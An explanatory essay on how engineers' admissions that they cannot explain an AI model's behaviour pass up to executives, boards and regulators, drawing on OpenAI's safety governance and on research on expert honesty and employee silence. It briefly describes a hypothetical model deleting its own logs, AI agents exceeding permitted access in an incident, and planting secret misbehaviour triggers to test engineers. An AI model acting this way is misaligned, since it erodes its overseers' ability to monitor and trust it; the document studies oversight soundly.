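# How Admissions of Not Understanding a System Travel Up Organizational Hierarchies

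## What it means to admit that a system is not understood

Organizations often depend on systems that their own engineers cannot fully explain. A chemical plant may have a reactor that runs hot on certain days for reasons nobody has found, and a bank may price loans with a statistical model whose stranger results its analysts can reproduce but not explain. The people who decide whether to keep such a system running, or to sell it, rarely work on it themselves and know it mostly through reports. An executive, a director or a regulator learns that nobody understands some part of a system only if an engineer admits it and the managers in between pass the admission on. Economists have modeled when experts admit ignorance, organizational researchers have studied why employees keep quiet, and accident investigators have traced individual warnings through individual companies. The problem is now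 pressing for companies that build AI, because their main product is such a system.

A system is opaque when its own builders cannot explain or reliably predict its behaviour. Explaining and predicting usually go together, but it is possible to do one without the other. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years, knowing what it would do to a fever, before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. A physicist can write down the equations that govern a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) and still be unable to predict where it will be in a few minutes.

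### Three statements that sound alike

Suppose a company is testing a new AI model, and the model deletes its own log files in 3 of 200 test runs. An engineer who reports this to a manager could mean any of three things.

"It is broken" describes a known fault, such as a clean-up script that runs too early and deletes the logs. The manager can ask what the repair will cost and how long it will take. "It might fail" is a forecast. If the engineer expects the model to lose its logs in about 1.5% of runs, the manager can weigh that risk against the value of releasing the model on time. "We don't know why it does this" means that the engineer has no explanation. The manager can do much less with this, because nobody can estimate a repair without knowing what to repair.

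Not understanding a failure also makes it harder to forecast, which is easier to overlook. A failure rate measured in tests carries over to ordinary use only if whatever triggers the failure is about as common in both. Suppose the trigger is present in 2% of test runs, and the model deletes its logs in three quarters of those. The measured rate is 0.02 × 0.75, or 1.5%. If the same trigger is present in 40% of customers' runs, the rate in use is 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%. If the trigger is some quirk of the test computers, the rate in use is zero. An engineer who does not know the trigger cannot tell these cases apart, and running the same test another thousand times would only make the estimate of the test rate more precise, without showing the rate in use.

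An unexplained system is not necessarily dangerous. Doctors in 1950 could reasonably prescribe aspirin without knowing how it worked, because they had decades of experience with it, and neither the drug nor the way patients' bodies worked had changed much in that time. A long record under stable conditions can stand in for an explanation. AI companies arguably have a weaker case, since they replace their models every few months and customers keep finding new uses for them.

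### Where the lack of understanding comes from

A person can also fail to understand a system for reasons that have little to do with the system. In a 2016 article on machine learning, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell, a sociologist then at the University of California, Berkeley, used the word opacity more broadly, for anything that keeps a person from seeing how an algorithm reaches its result. Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state hides the workings, perhaps to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of training, because most people cannot read or write code. The third is the system itself. Even a trained reader with full access may be unable to follow a procedure that combines thousands of variables in ways that match no human style of reasoning. Burrell's example was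 a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits without dividing the job into steps a person would find natural, such as looking for a closed loop or a horizontal bar.

Opacity in the narrower sense defined above covers only systems that their own builders cannot follow. Disclosure can remedy secrecy and education can remedy a lack of training, but neither helps much with such a system.

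When a technical briefing makes no sense to a chief executive, the researchers may have withheld something, the executive may lack the mathematics, or there may be no explanation to give. All three may well be true at once, and they feel much the same to the executive. The executive will naturally assume that the person giving the briefing understands the system, so if that person doesn't, someone has to say so explicitly.

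Trained neural networks have the third kind of opacity because of how engineers make them. A network is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The numbers start out more or less random. A training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every number slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. No engineer writes a rule such as "keep the log files", so when the finished network deletes them, there is no line of code that shows why. An engineer can inspect every parameter and recompute the output exactly, but that only reproduces the behaviour without explaining it.

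Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, described AI models as "grown more than designed". In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalization, meaning how a network will act in situations its training did not cover. Companies therefore rely on observing how models behave. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares this to testing a person, since researchers give the model a task and see what it does. Every leading laboratory also has a team working on interpretability, which tries to read a network's internal workings directly. Those teams can explain some small mechanisms, but Pachocki compares the work to neuroscience and concedes that there is still no description of how the whole network works that anyone can fully understand.

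### General and specific admissions

That concession is a general admission, which is a statement, not tied to any decision, that a whole class of systems is poorly understood. For example, a company president might tell a conference, "Nobody really knows how these models work." In a specific admission, the speaker tells someone who must decide about a particular system that a particular behaviour of that system is unexplained. The engineer in the log-file case would make one by writing to the head of the release, "The model deleted its logs in 3 of 200 runs. We spent a week on it and cannot say why. You are deciding on Thursday."

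Both statements may be true and sincere, but the general admission applies equally to the model a company is about to release, to last year's model and to a competitor's, so it gives nobody a reason to treat Thursday's decision differently from any other. It does bear on whether to build such systems at all, and people who want development to slow down cite it in that debate. The specific admission is about one model and one choice. It also has a sender and a recipient, so someone can later ask what the recipient did about it.

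For the same reason, frequent general admissions are poor evidence that specific ones are moving up the hierarchy. Leaders of AI companies say in public that they do not fully understand their products, but a board could hear this every month and never learn about the log files.

### The route upward in an AI company

In an AI company, a specific admission typically starts with a researcher and passes through a team lead, safety staff, an executive advisory group and a board committee before it reaches a regulator. OpenAI is a convenient example because it has published the upper part of this route, mostly in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for the most severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* adds the links to Californian and European law. When it released this second document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework*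 as still the foundation of its approach.

At the lowest levels, as in any research organization, a researcher who sees something odd mentions it to a team lead, who judges whether it deserves the safety staff's time. Much of this happens in conversation and leaves little record. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule that replaces the conversation for one kind of event. When automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Their uncertainty is enough reason to stop, and they don't have to persuade a manager first.

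Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the safety staff report their findings upward in writing, mainly in a Capabilities Report, on what a model can do, and a Safeguards Report, on the protections around it. There is some dispute over who does this work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI maintains that the team remains.

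The reports reach the Safety Advisory Group, a panel that reviews each deployment the policy covers, judges how much risk remains and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, appoints the group's members and its chair, and may act without consulting the group. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". One argument for the arrangement is that it leaves one identifiable person answerable for the outcome and keeps a committee from stalling a launch indefinitely. However, outside reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the group. An engineer's admission therefore has to persuade both the group and the executive who appoints its members.

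The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in 2024 (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, described its job as overseeing risk management and, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), called the role "important and challenging." The committee can review decisions and require reports from the leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. These are strong powers, but directors have to know what to ask for, and a director who has never heard of the log files has no reason to demand a report on them.

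The last step is reporting outside the company, and OpenAI handles risk assessments and incidents separately. It documents its risk assessments in model reports that serve both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees the European side. When an incident occurs, staff triage and investigate it, then check whether the law requires the company to notify the authorities.

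OpenAI also has channels outside the usual reporting line, though none clearly fits an unexplained behaviour. Any employee may raise a concern about a violation of the *Preparedness Framework* or about how the company carries it out, but a researcher who is puzzled by a model may not have seen anyone break a rule. An employee may also escalate a possible safety incident. Staff must then decide whether the event counts as one, and three missing log files may not qualify. The closest match is a fast track to the advisory group for a rapidly developing risk of severe harm, for which OpenAI gives the example of "a change in our understanding of model safety". That wording would cover a discovery that the company understands a model less well than it had believed, if someone thought the danger severe and urgent.

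OpenAI's rules are inconsistent about how to treat ignorance. When judging capabilities, OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because the company was "unable to rule out" that the model had. In the same document, OpenAI describes an incident investigation as including "determining the root cause", but does not say what investigators should record if they cannot find one.

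Parts of this route are also changing. The *Preparedness Framework* ties the advisory group's review to deployments, so an unexplained result during training might have had no bearing on a formal decision for months. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. The following month, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers research, internal use and public release as separate stages. Reviews at earlier stages would give engineers more occasions to answer "we don't know why" when someone asks.

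### Four ways an admission fails

An admission can be lost or weakened at any point along this route, as the log-file case shows. The engineer may never make it, having decided that three runs in 200 are not worth reporting or that a week without an answer looks bad. If the engineer does write it down, the team lead may soften "we cannot say why" to "we are still looking into some logging irregularities". A reader can still tell that something is unexplained, but no longer feels any need to act on it.

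When someone enters unexplained deletions in a tracking system as a "logging bug", an admission of not understanding looks like a report of a known fault. Readers further up the hierarchy will assume that a repair exists and that someone is working on it. This can happen without anyone lying, because the form may have offered no other category.

An admission can also arrive intact without its readers recognizing that it is important. It may be accurately worded in an appendix to the Safeguards Report, but nobody on the advisory group connects it with the decision they are making. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in 2026. Weeks before a serious breach, a team noticed AI agents doing things they should not have been able to do, but the significance was "not apparent to the leaders" handling a related incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

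There are four possible reasons why an executive did not know that a system was not understood. Staff may have played down their ignorance, as sometimes happens. An engineer may have been candid but the summary careless, or the summary may have been candid but nobody read it closely. Or nobody may have noticed the behaviour in the first place, in which case there was nothing to admit and the failure was one of monitoring. The executive's ignorance alone does not show which of these happened. Testing whether staff understate opacity therefore requires records from each step: what the engineer wrote at the time, what the team lead forwarded, what the report contained and what the advisory group discussed.

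Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, wrote to the bodies that oversee safety there. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly before the dismissals, but that former colleagues had since become afraid to speak. The three had an obvious stake in this contrast. They were also writing about safety concerns in general, which people may voice freely while still hesitating to tell a manager that they cannot explain a particular result.

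## Why experts guess instead of saying they do not know

An engineer may hesitate to tell a manager "we can't explain this" even in a company where nobody would punish the remark. Managers often cannot judge technical work directly, so they judge engineers partly on whether they have answers. The working paper *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) opens with a story by the writer Michael Lewis about Daryl Morey, later a basketball executive. When Morey interviewed for a job at the consulting firm McKinsey, the interviewers told him he was not certain enough of his opinions. He explained that he wasn't certain. They replied that the firm billed clients half a million dollars a year, so its consultants had to be sure.

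### A model of expert advice

*I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) presents a mathematical model of the pressure on experts to guess instead of admitting they do not know. In the model, a decision maker consults an expert about a question with two possible answers. In the running example, the head of an environmental agency must decide how strictly to regulate a chemical without knowing whether it harms people.

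The expert is either competent or incompetent, and the question is answerable only if existing research settles it. A competent expert learns either the answer or that nobody could know it. An incompetent expert learns nothing, not even whether the question is answerable.

The expert then reports "harmful", "harmless" or "I don't know", and the agency head chooses a rule. The agency head may learn more later, and then estimates how likely the expert is to be competent. The expert cares mainly about this estimate, because future work depends on it. Neither is biased toward "harmful" or "harmless", and both know in advance what share of experts are competent and what share of questions can be answered.

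Suppose that 60% of experts are competent, half of all questions are answerable, and the chemical is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. Then 30% of cases involve a competent expert and an answerable question, 30% involve a competent expert and an unanswerable question, and 40% involve an incompetent expert. If everyone is honest, only experts who know the answer give one, so an answer raises the estimated probability that the expert is competent from 0.60 to 1. In the other 70% of cases, the expert says "I don't know" and the estimate falls to 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. An expert who does not know can therefore raise the estimate from 0.43 to 1 by picking an answer and sounding sure, and has no reason not to if nobody ever checks.

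The penalty for saying "I don't know" depends on how often such questions can be answered. If 95% of them were answerable, the admission would cut the estimate from 0.60 to about 0.07. If only 10% were, the estimate would fall only to 0.57. An executive who learned the trade on conventional software, where a patient engineer can usually trace a bug, may assume a figure near 95% when an AI researcher cannot explain a model. Backus and Little assume that both sides know the true figure, but the same arithmetic applies to an executive who has it wrong. It may also help explain why leaders of AI companies make general admissions so readily, since failing to explain a whole class of systems that nobody can explain does not reflect badly on anyone in particular.

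### Checking the answer afterwards

Checking later whether the expert was right does not remove the incentive to guess. Suppose the agency head eventually learns whether the chemical was harmful. A guess at even odds is right half the time, and the agency head's estimate of the expert's competence then rises to 1. A wrong guess shows that the expert did not know the answer, which is all "I don't know" would have revealed, so the estimate is again 0.43. Guessing gives the expert an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.43, or about 0.71, compared with 0.43 for saying "I don't know."

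The agency head could threaten to treat every wrong answer as proof of incompetence. That would fail in this example because a guess would still be worth 0.50 on average, but it could work elsewhere. If 90% of experts were competent, the estimate after "I don't know" would be about 0.82, and an expert would be foolish to risk that on a coin flip.

Backus and Little argue that a decision maker cannot credibly threaten to think worse of an expert for guessing wrong than for admitting ignorance. When a question is unanswerable, a competent expert knows no more about the answer than an incompetent one and has the same incentive to guess, so a wrong guess doesn't show which kind of expert made it. Their model adapts a Markov restriction from the theory of repeated games, requiring experts with identical incentives to behave identically and the decision maker's beliefs to take account of this.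 Their result that checking answers never produces an admission when the expert cares only about reputation depends on this restriction. In an appendix, they show that some honest outcomes are possible without it, though they consider them fragile. Real managers may well think worse of someone who was confidently wrong than of someone who admitted ignorance, and if so, checking answers would deter some guessing.

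Guessing also makes the advice of informed experts less useful. If 30% of experts know the answer and the other 70% guess at random, half the guesses are right, so 65% of all answers are right. The agency head cannot tell informed answers from guesses and has to discount them all. In the model, an ideal decision is worth 1 and other decisions lose value with the square of their distance from the ideal, so a moderate rule is the best choice when nobody knows. The average decision is worth 0.75 with no expert, 0.825 with honest advice, and only about 0.77 when uninformed experts guess. Guessing therefore removes roughly 70% of the benefit of having an expert.

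### Checking whether anyone could have known

In a difficulty check, the agency head learns whether the research could have settled the question, but never learns whether the chemical is harmful. If everyone is honest and the question proves unanswerable, the agency head's estimate of an expert who said "I don't know" stays at 0.60, because every expert would have said the same. The estimate of an expert who gave an answer drops to zero, even if the answer happens to be true, because nobody could have known it. A competent expert can see that the question is unanswerable and so has every reason to admit it.

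An incompetent expert cannot tell whether a question is answerable. Saying "I don't know" earns 0.60 if it is unanswerable and zero if it is answerable, since a competent expert would have known the answer. A guess earns 1 if the question is answerable and zero otherwise. If the two cases are equally likely, saying "I don't know" averages 0.30 and guessing averages 0.50. The incompetent expert would therefore rather guess, so not all experts will be honest.

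Backus and Little derive that if *p* is the share of experts who are competent, a difficulty check alone supports full honesty only when the share of answerable questions is at most *p*/(1 + *p*). Here that limit is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%, but half the questions are answerable, so honesty is only partial. Competent experts admit ignorance whenever they don't know the answer, while incompetent experts do so half the time. Admitting ignorance about an unanswerable question now improves an expert's reputation, from 0.60 to 0.75, because half of the incompetent experts reveal their incompetence by guessing.

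The table compares the possible checks, using the same numbers and assuming the expert cares at least slightly about the decision. The last column shows how much of the benefit of fully honest advice the decision maker keeps.

| What the decision maker later learns | Competent experts who do not know | Incompetent experts | Answers that are right | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Guess | Guess | 65% | 30% |
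| Whether the answer was right | Guess | Guess | 65% | 30% |
| Whether the question was answerable | Admit it | Admit it half the time | 80% | 60% |
| Both | Admit it | Admit it | 100% | 100% |

When a difficulty check is the only check, an expert who knows that the chemical is harmful but doesn't care about the decision has no reason to say "harmful" rather than "harmless", because nobody will ever find out which was true. Even a slight preference for good decisions gives the expert a reason to tell the truth. The checks make honesty possible but don't guarantee it, because every version of the model also has an outcome in which experts' answers carry no information and nobody listens.

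Easier questions can therefore lead to worse decisions. If the share of answerable questions rises from 37.5% to 50%, competent experts know more, but incompetent experts start to guess, and the average value of a decision falls from 0.806 to 0.795. Once the share passes 62.5%, incompetent experts always guess, so anyone who says "I don't know" must be competent. Backus and Little associate this range, where qualified people mostly handle problems they know how to solve, with ordinary business in companies and bureaucracies. If they are right, a manager in such a place who marks down the only engineer to admit ignorance may be penalizing a competent one.

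### When the expert cares about the decision

An expert who cares enough about the outcome will admit ignorance without any check. The *Supplemental Information for "I Don't Know"* (Backus and Little, 2020) gives an example in which reputation and the quality of the decision are each measured from 0 to 1. With no check, all experts are honest only if they give the decision about 2.3 times as much weight as reputation. Checking answers lowers this ratio to about 1.1, and checking difficulty lowers it to 0.8.

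With no check, or with a check on answers alone, an expert who cares even slightly too little about the decision never admits ignorance. With a check on the question's difficulty, competent experts who care that little still admit it. A check on answers is therefore still useful among people who already care a great deal about the decision. A safety researcher who believes that a bad release could kill people may care that much, but an engineer puzzling over a few missing log files probably doesn't.

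### Leaving out the conditions

Experts can also give sound advice but leave out the circumstances in which it fails. An engineer might say "release the model" when "release it only to customers who run it for short sessions" would be more useful. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) models this choice. In the model, adding a condition improves the advice only if the expert is competent, and neither the expert nor the listener knows whether the expert is. Only conditional advice produces results that test the expert's competence.

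Suppose an expert has a 25% chance of being competent. In one of Davies's numerical examples, unconditional advice is right half the time. Conditional advice is right 90% of the time if the expert is competent and 50% if not, or 60% overall. If the conditional advice proves right, the listener's estimate that the expert is competent rises from 25% to 37.5%. If it proves wrong, the estimate falls to about 6%. Weighted by the likelihood of each result, the average estimate is still 25%, so an expert whose rewards rise in proportion to reputation loses nothing by stating the condition and therefore states it.

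Many people's rewards work differently. Someone who barely meets the standard for keeping a job has much to lose from looking worse and little to gain from looking better. Davies represents this by making the reward proportional to the square root of the listener's estimate. The expert then states the condition only if the largest possible reward for reputation is less than about 3.07 times the value of one correct decision. A job that will last for years could easily be worth more than that.

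Davies's competent experts hide knowledge, while the uninformed experts in Backus and Little's model pretend to have it. In both cases the listener gets a recommendation without being told its limits. Davies proposes reducing what experts stand to lose, either by making their pay depend less on perceived competence or by deciding in advance whether to rehire them. Someone reporting on an AI model would then know that they wouldn't lose their place on the next project if a qualified recommendation turned out badly.

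### Whether listeners punish doubt

Both models assume that listeners reason dispassionately about what an expert says, and psychologists have tested how people actually react to uncertain advice. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and forecast it. They also rated the advice (nine studies) or chose between two advisers (two studies). Participants judged advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones, but did not penalise advisers for giving a range of outcomes, stating a numerical probability or saying that one event was "more likely" than another.

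When participants chose between advisers, most preferred the one who expressed uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The one exception was the word "probably", which participants disliked when an otherwise confident adviser added it.

Later studies tested whether people follow such advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let participants choose between their own forecast and an adviser's, which sometimes came with a confidence interval, a range within which the true figure should fall. In all but one of the studies that made this comparison, participants were more likely to take the adviser's forecast when it included the interval, though in some the difference was too small to rule out chance. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that stating uncertainty reduced trust in published facts and figures only a little, and mostly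 when the uncertainty was stated in words rather than numbers.

These results suggest that listeners do not punish all doubt, but they are less encouraging for an engineer with an unexplained fault. A range or a probability describes the event, whereas "we cannot say why it does this" sounds much more like "not sure", which describes the speaker. *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, a psychological review, suggests that uncertainty may embarrass people less when the facts are still undetermined than when the facts exist and they don't know them. This is the review's assumption, but it fits the difference between an unanswerable question and an expert who lacks the answer. A model's behaviour certainly has a cause, so an engineer who cannot find it is in the more embarrassing position.

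The experiments also concern forecasts, not explanations, and the participants were not managers deciding whom to promote. An engineer can still apply a lesson from them by combining the admission with whatever can be measured. For example, the engineer could report that the model deleted its logs in 3 of 200 runs, that tests ruled out two suspected causes, and that the actual cause is unknown.

### Why experts hold back anyway

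In *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology), Fischhoff (2012) gives several reasons why experts are reluctant to state their uncertainty in numbers. Some think a number would make their doubt look more precise than it is. Others assume the doubt is too obvious to mention, or that a lay audience couldn't make sense of it. Many were never taught how to summarize what they don't know. Some expect criticism, which Fischhoff grants can be realistic because an organization may reward bravado or vagueness over candour.

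Several of these reasons involve no dishonesty, and a difficulty check would do little about them. An engineer who thinks everyone already knows the model is a mystery will not write it down, even if it is safe to do so. Fischhoff advises decision makers to explain what the decision is and how it depends on the uncertainty, to insist on a standard way of expressing that uncertainty, and to stand by people who are candid.

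Vague wording can mislead even when experts mean to disclose their doubts. Fischhoff retells a case from Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis. A 1951 intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

Fischhoff also recommends scoring experts on many forecasts instead of judging them on one. Good weather forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that it rains about 70% of the time when they give rain a 70% chance. Scoring a long record of forecasts rewards an expert for saying "50%" when they have no idea, whereas checking a single answer does not. But the scorer still needs to know how hard the task was. Fischhoff notes that a forecaster in Oregon's Willamette Valley could often be right just by predicting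 rain in winter and none in summer. Experts' explanations of faults in AI models are harder to score, because each fault may raise a new kind of question and its true cause may never be found.

### A difficulty check for a machine-learning system

In the log-file case, checking the answer would mean testing the proposed cause. If the engineer says that the model deletes its logs when the disk is nearly full, a colleague can fill the disk and see whether the deletions become more common. A difficulty check would instead mean judging whether a competent team could have found the cause with the same model, records, tools and week of work.

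The most direct way to find out whether a question was answerable is to have a second team try. If that team finds a cause that survives testing, the question was answerable. If it fails, the question is more likely to have been unanswerable, though both teams may have missed the same thing. It takes less work to have other experts judge only whether the question is answerable, which resembles the peer review that Backus and Little suggest. A reviewer might notice that the test system never recorded what the model was doing just before each deletion. In that case, even a skilled team could not have found the cause from those records, and the useful response would be to record more in the next round of tests.

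A company could also measure how often engineers can answer such questions. It could train models to misbehave in response to secret triggers, give them to engineers who do not know the triggers, and count how many the engineers find. If they found 2 of 20, an executive would have good reason not to treat an unexplained behaviour as a sign of poor work. The figure would be only a rough guide, since a planted trigger may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident in training.

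Backus and Little treat answerability as a fixed property of the question. For questions about a neural network, answerability changes with the available tools. A behaviour that nobody can explain in March may have an explanation by June, if interpretability methods improve or someone collects better records. A fair check has to be based on what a competent team could have found at the time. Otherwise, later advances in research would make honest admissions look like incompetence.

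The check can come after the decision because it works through what the engineer expects. A review in the month after a Thursday release could still encourage candour on Wednesday, as long as the engineer knew it was coming. If the engineer guessed anyway, the review would not by itself make Thursday's release safer.

Most executives lack the technical knowledge to carry out such a check, which is also why they need the engineer's advice. Backus and Little argued in the working paper that companies facing many hard questions should have experts managed by other experts, in semi-independent research labs, and noted that technology firms were already hiring academic economists to lead such groups. At an AI company, the natural candidates to do the checking are research managers who still do technical work, interpretability researchers from outside the project, and external evaluators with enough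 access to rerun the tests.

Reviewers also have reputations to protect, which can affect how they judge whether a fault's cause could have been found. Colleagues from the same department may be quick to agree that nobody could have found it, particularly if they expect the engineer to review their own work soon. A rival team may be tempted to say it was easy to find. The rival team's claim is simpler to test, because they can be asked to find the cause themselves. Reviewers who say nobody could have found it should at least have to list which records were missing and which experiments the first team could not have run.

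## Why staff stay silent and managers do not ask

The expert in Backus and Little's model always answers, even if only with a guess, but an engineer in a company can also say nothing. If nobody asks about the missing log files, for example, the engineer can write an accurate report on the release without mentioning them. Organizational researchers use the term "employee silence" for withholding information or concerns from people who could act on them. Their research mostly covers complaints and bad news, and it finds causes among both staff and managers.

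### Reluctance to carry bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people hold back bad news simply because it is bad. Students in an experiment learned that another participant should phone home, either for good news or for bad. They passed on the good news more readily and more fully. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to exclude the obvious explanations, so the messenger had no history with the recipient, no connection to the news, and no obvious reward or punishment to expect for delivering it. They called the result the MUM effect, short for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages".

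Some of this reluctance may be kindness. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment with 309 participants, in which people were more reluctant to give bad news than good, whether the recipient contacted them in person, by text message or by email. They seemed to be held back more by a private fear of distressing the recipient than by a wish to protect their own image, the motive earlier work had emphasized.

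Rank seems to make the effect stronger. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews several older studies in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to superiors. Those who hoped for promotion or distrusted their supervisor appeared to do this most, though the evidence on this was inconsistent.

### What employees keep to themselves

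Milliken and her coauthors interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) recalled feeling unable to raise an issue with a boss even though they thought it was important. This figure is limited evidence of how common the problem is, because the participants were part-time MBA students at one university who had volunteered for a study of when people speak up, and a single occasion was enough to count. When asked how they felt in general, about half said they were comfortable raising concerns.

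In explaining their silence, 30% said they feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 27.5% feared damaging a relationship they relied on. A quarter thought speaking up would change nothing. Only 22.5% mentioned retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion, and 20% did not want to hurt or embarrass somebody else. Most people gave more than one reason, and about a third also mentioned their own inexperience or low rank. A company that credibly promises not to punish anyone would therefore address only some of these reasons. It cannot promise, for example, that colleagues will keep sharing information with someone they now see as difficult.

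Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said their colleagues also knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it. Several had become cautious after seeing what happened to others. An executive in such a company may be the only person in the room who doesn't know about a problem, and may mistake the silence for agreement.

Many people also stay silent without weighing any particular risk. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies, starting with interviews in a large corporation, of the unstated rules that employees follow about speaking up. These include not criticizing something the boss may feel attached to, not going over the boss's head, not embarrassing the boss in front of others, and not speaking without solid data or a solution. Employees also take it for granted that speaking up harms a career. In a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees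 keep their mouths shut*, Detert and Edmondson write that people may experience their unwillingness to speak as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than as fear.

The rule about data and solutions discourages people from admitting that they don't understand something. The engineer in the log-file case has seen three odd runs but has no cause or fix to propose. Someone who follows the rule will keep investigating until they have something to present, and Thursday's release will go ahead in the meantime. The engineer may wait like this without being afraid of anybody, and may even think of it as professionalism.

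Amy Edmondson, a coauthor of that study, is better known for research on psychological safety, the shared belief in a team that its members will not be punished or humiliated for speaking up. That research began with a study of eight hospital units, published in 1996. Edmondson expected better-led nursing teams to make fewer medication errors, but the units with better leadership scores had more recorded errors. An observer who did not know the scores then described how openly each unit discussed mistakes, and the more open units had the higher error counts. Edmondson concluded that staff there were probably more willing to report errors, not more likely to make them. Eight units is a very small sample, but the study explains why a manager cannot take a low number of reports as good news. A later survey of 51 teams at a manufacturer, published in 1999, linked psychological safety to behaviour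 such as asking for help and discussing errors.

### Status reports in software projects

The closest technical parallel is research on software projects, whose managers regularly report progress to executives. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* distinguishes two ways these reports can go wrong. Project managers may misjudge the state of the project (error) or describe it as better than they believe it is (bias). The two can add up, as when a project is in serious trouble but its manager sees only moderate trouble and reports that everything is on track.

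One estimate of how often this happens comes from Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, and related research. According to a summary by Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, managers of high-risk projects slant their reports 60% of the time and are twice as likely to slant them towards optimism as towards pessimism, which means 40% of reports are too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic. The figures come from a simulation model that drew on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers. Nobody compared real reports with the true state of the projects, and Keil and colleagues acknowledge that the exact frequency of misreporting is unknown.

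Iacovou, Thompson and Smith (2009) surveyed 561 project managers about how they reported to their executives. Optimistic slanting was associated with poorer reporting, and poorer reporting with worse project performance. How much the managers slanted depended partly on the executive's power, how well the executive communicated and whether they trusted the executive. The survey cannot show whether poor reporting preceded poor performance, since a failing project also gives its manager more to hide. Still, it casts doubt on the common practice of putting a senior executive in charge of an important project to give it visibility. Carrier Management (2014), reporting on this line of research, warns that subordinates tend to report less accurately the more powerful they think the leader is.

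Closer checking can also backfire. Keil and colleagues studied nine IT projects in one US state, interviewing 95 people, some more than once. An oversight board there audited major projects and could cut off their funding. On some projects, staff thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and added nothing, so they reported defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and looked harder, which made staff more defensive. The study has no comparison group of unaudited projects, so it does not show that audits make reporting worse on average. It does suggest that the difficulty check Backus and Little propose works only if engineers believe the reviewers are trying to find out whether a question had an answer, not looking for someone to blame.

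### Managers who do not ask

Staff silence does more harm when executives don't ask about what they haven't been told. Morrison and Milliken argue in *Sounds of Silence* that many executives avoid negative feedback because they feel threatened by it, especially when it comes from subordinates. People tend to see criticism from subordinates as less accurate than criticism from superiors, and more threatening to their authority. Managers may therefore ignore it, question the critic's motives, or consult mainly people who already agree with them.

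Morrison and Milliken add a set of beliefs that managers seldom state: that employees look after their own interests, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. A manager who holds these beliefs will interpret an objection to a plan as resistance to change. Employees notice and stop objecting, and some become less committed. This seems to confirm the manager's low opinion of them. Rumour also discourages people from speaking up. If one person speaks up and later misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two events even if they were unrelated. Morrison and Milliken offer this as an untested theory, though they cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly.

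A manager who doesn't feel threatened can also fail to ask. The sociologist Ron Westrum described what he called the fallacy of centrality, in which experts assume that they would know if something important were happening. His example, in a 1982 article, was child abuse. The radiologist John Caffey published X-ray evidence of unexplained fractures in infants in 1946, but American doctors did not widely accept that parents were causing such injuries until the 1960s. Pediatricians saw children every day and were confident that they would have noticed abuse.

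Silence can be evidence that nothing is wrong, but how much an executive can learn from it depends on how often people would have spoken up. Suppose that 30% of new models have some serious behaviour that nobody can explain. If engineers report such behaviour 90% of the time, hearing nothing lowers the probability that it exists from 30% to about 4%. If they report it only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to about 23%. An executive who talks to many people will tend to assume the 90% rate, and cannot easily discover if it is really 30%, because unreported cases do not come up in those conversations.

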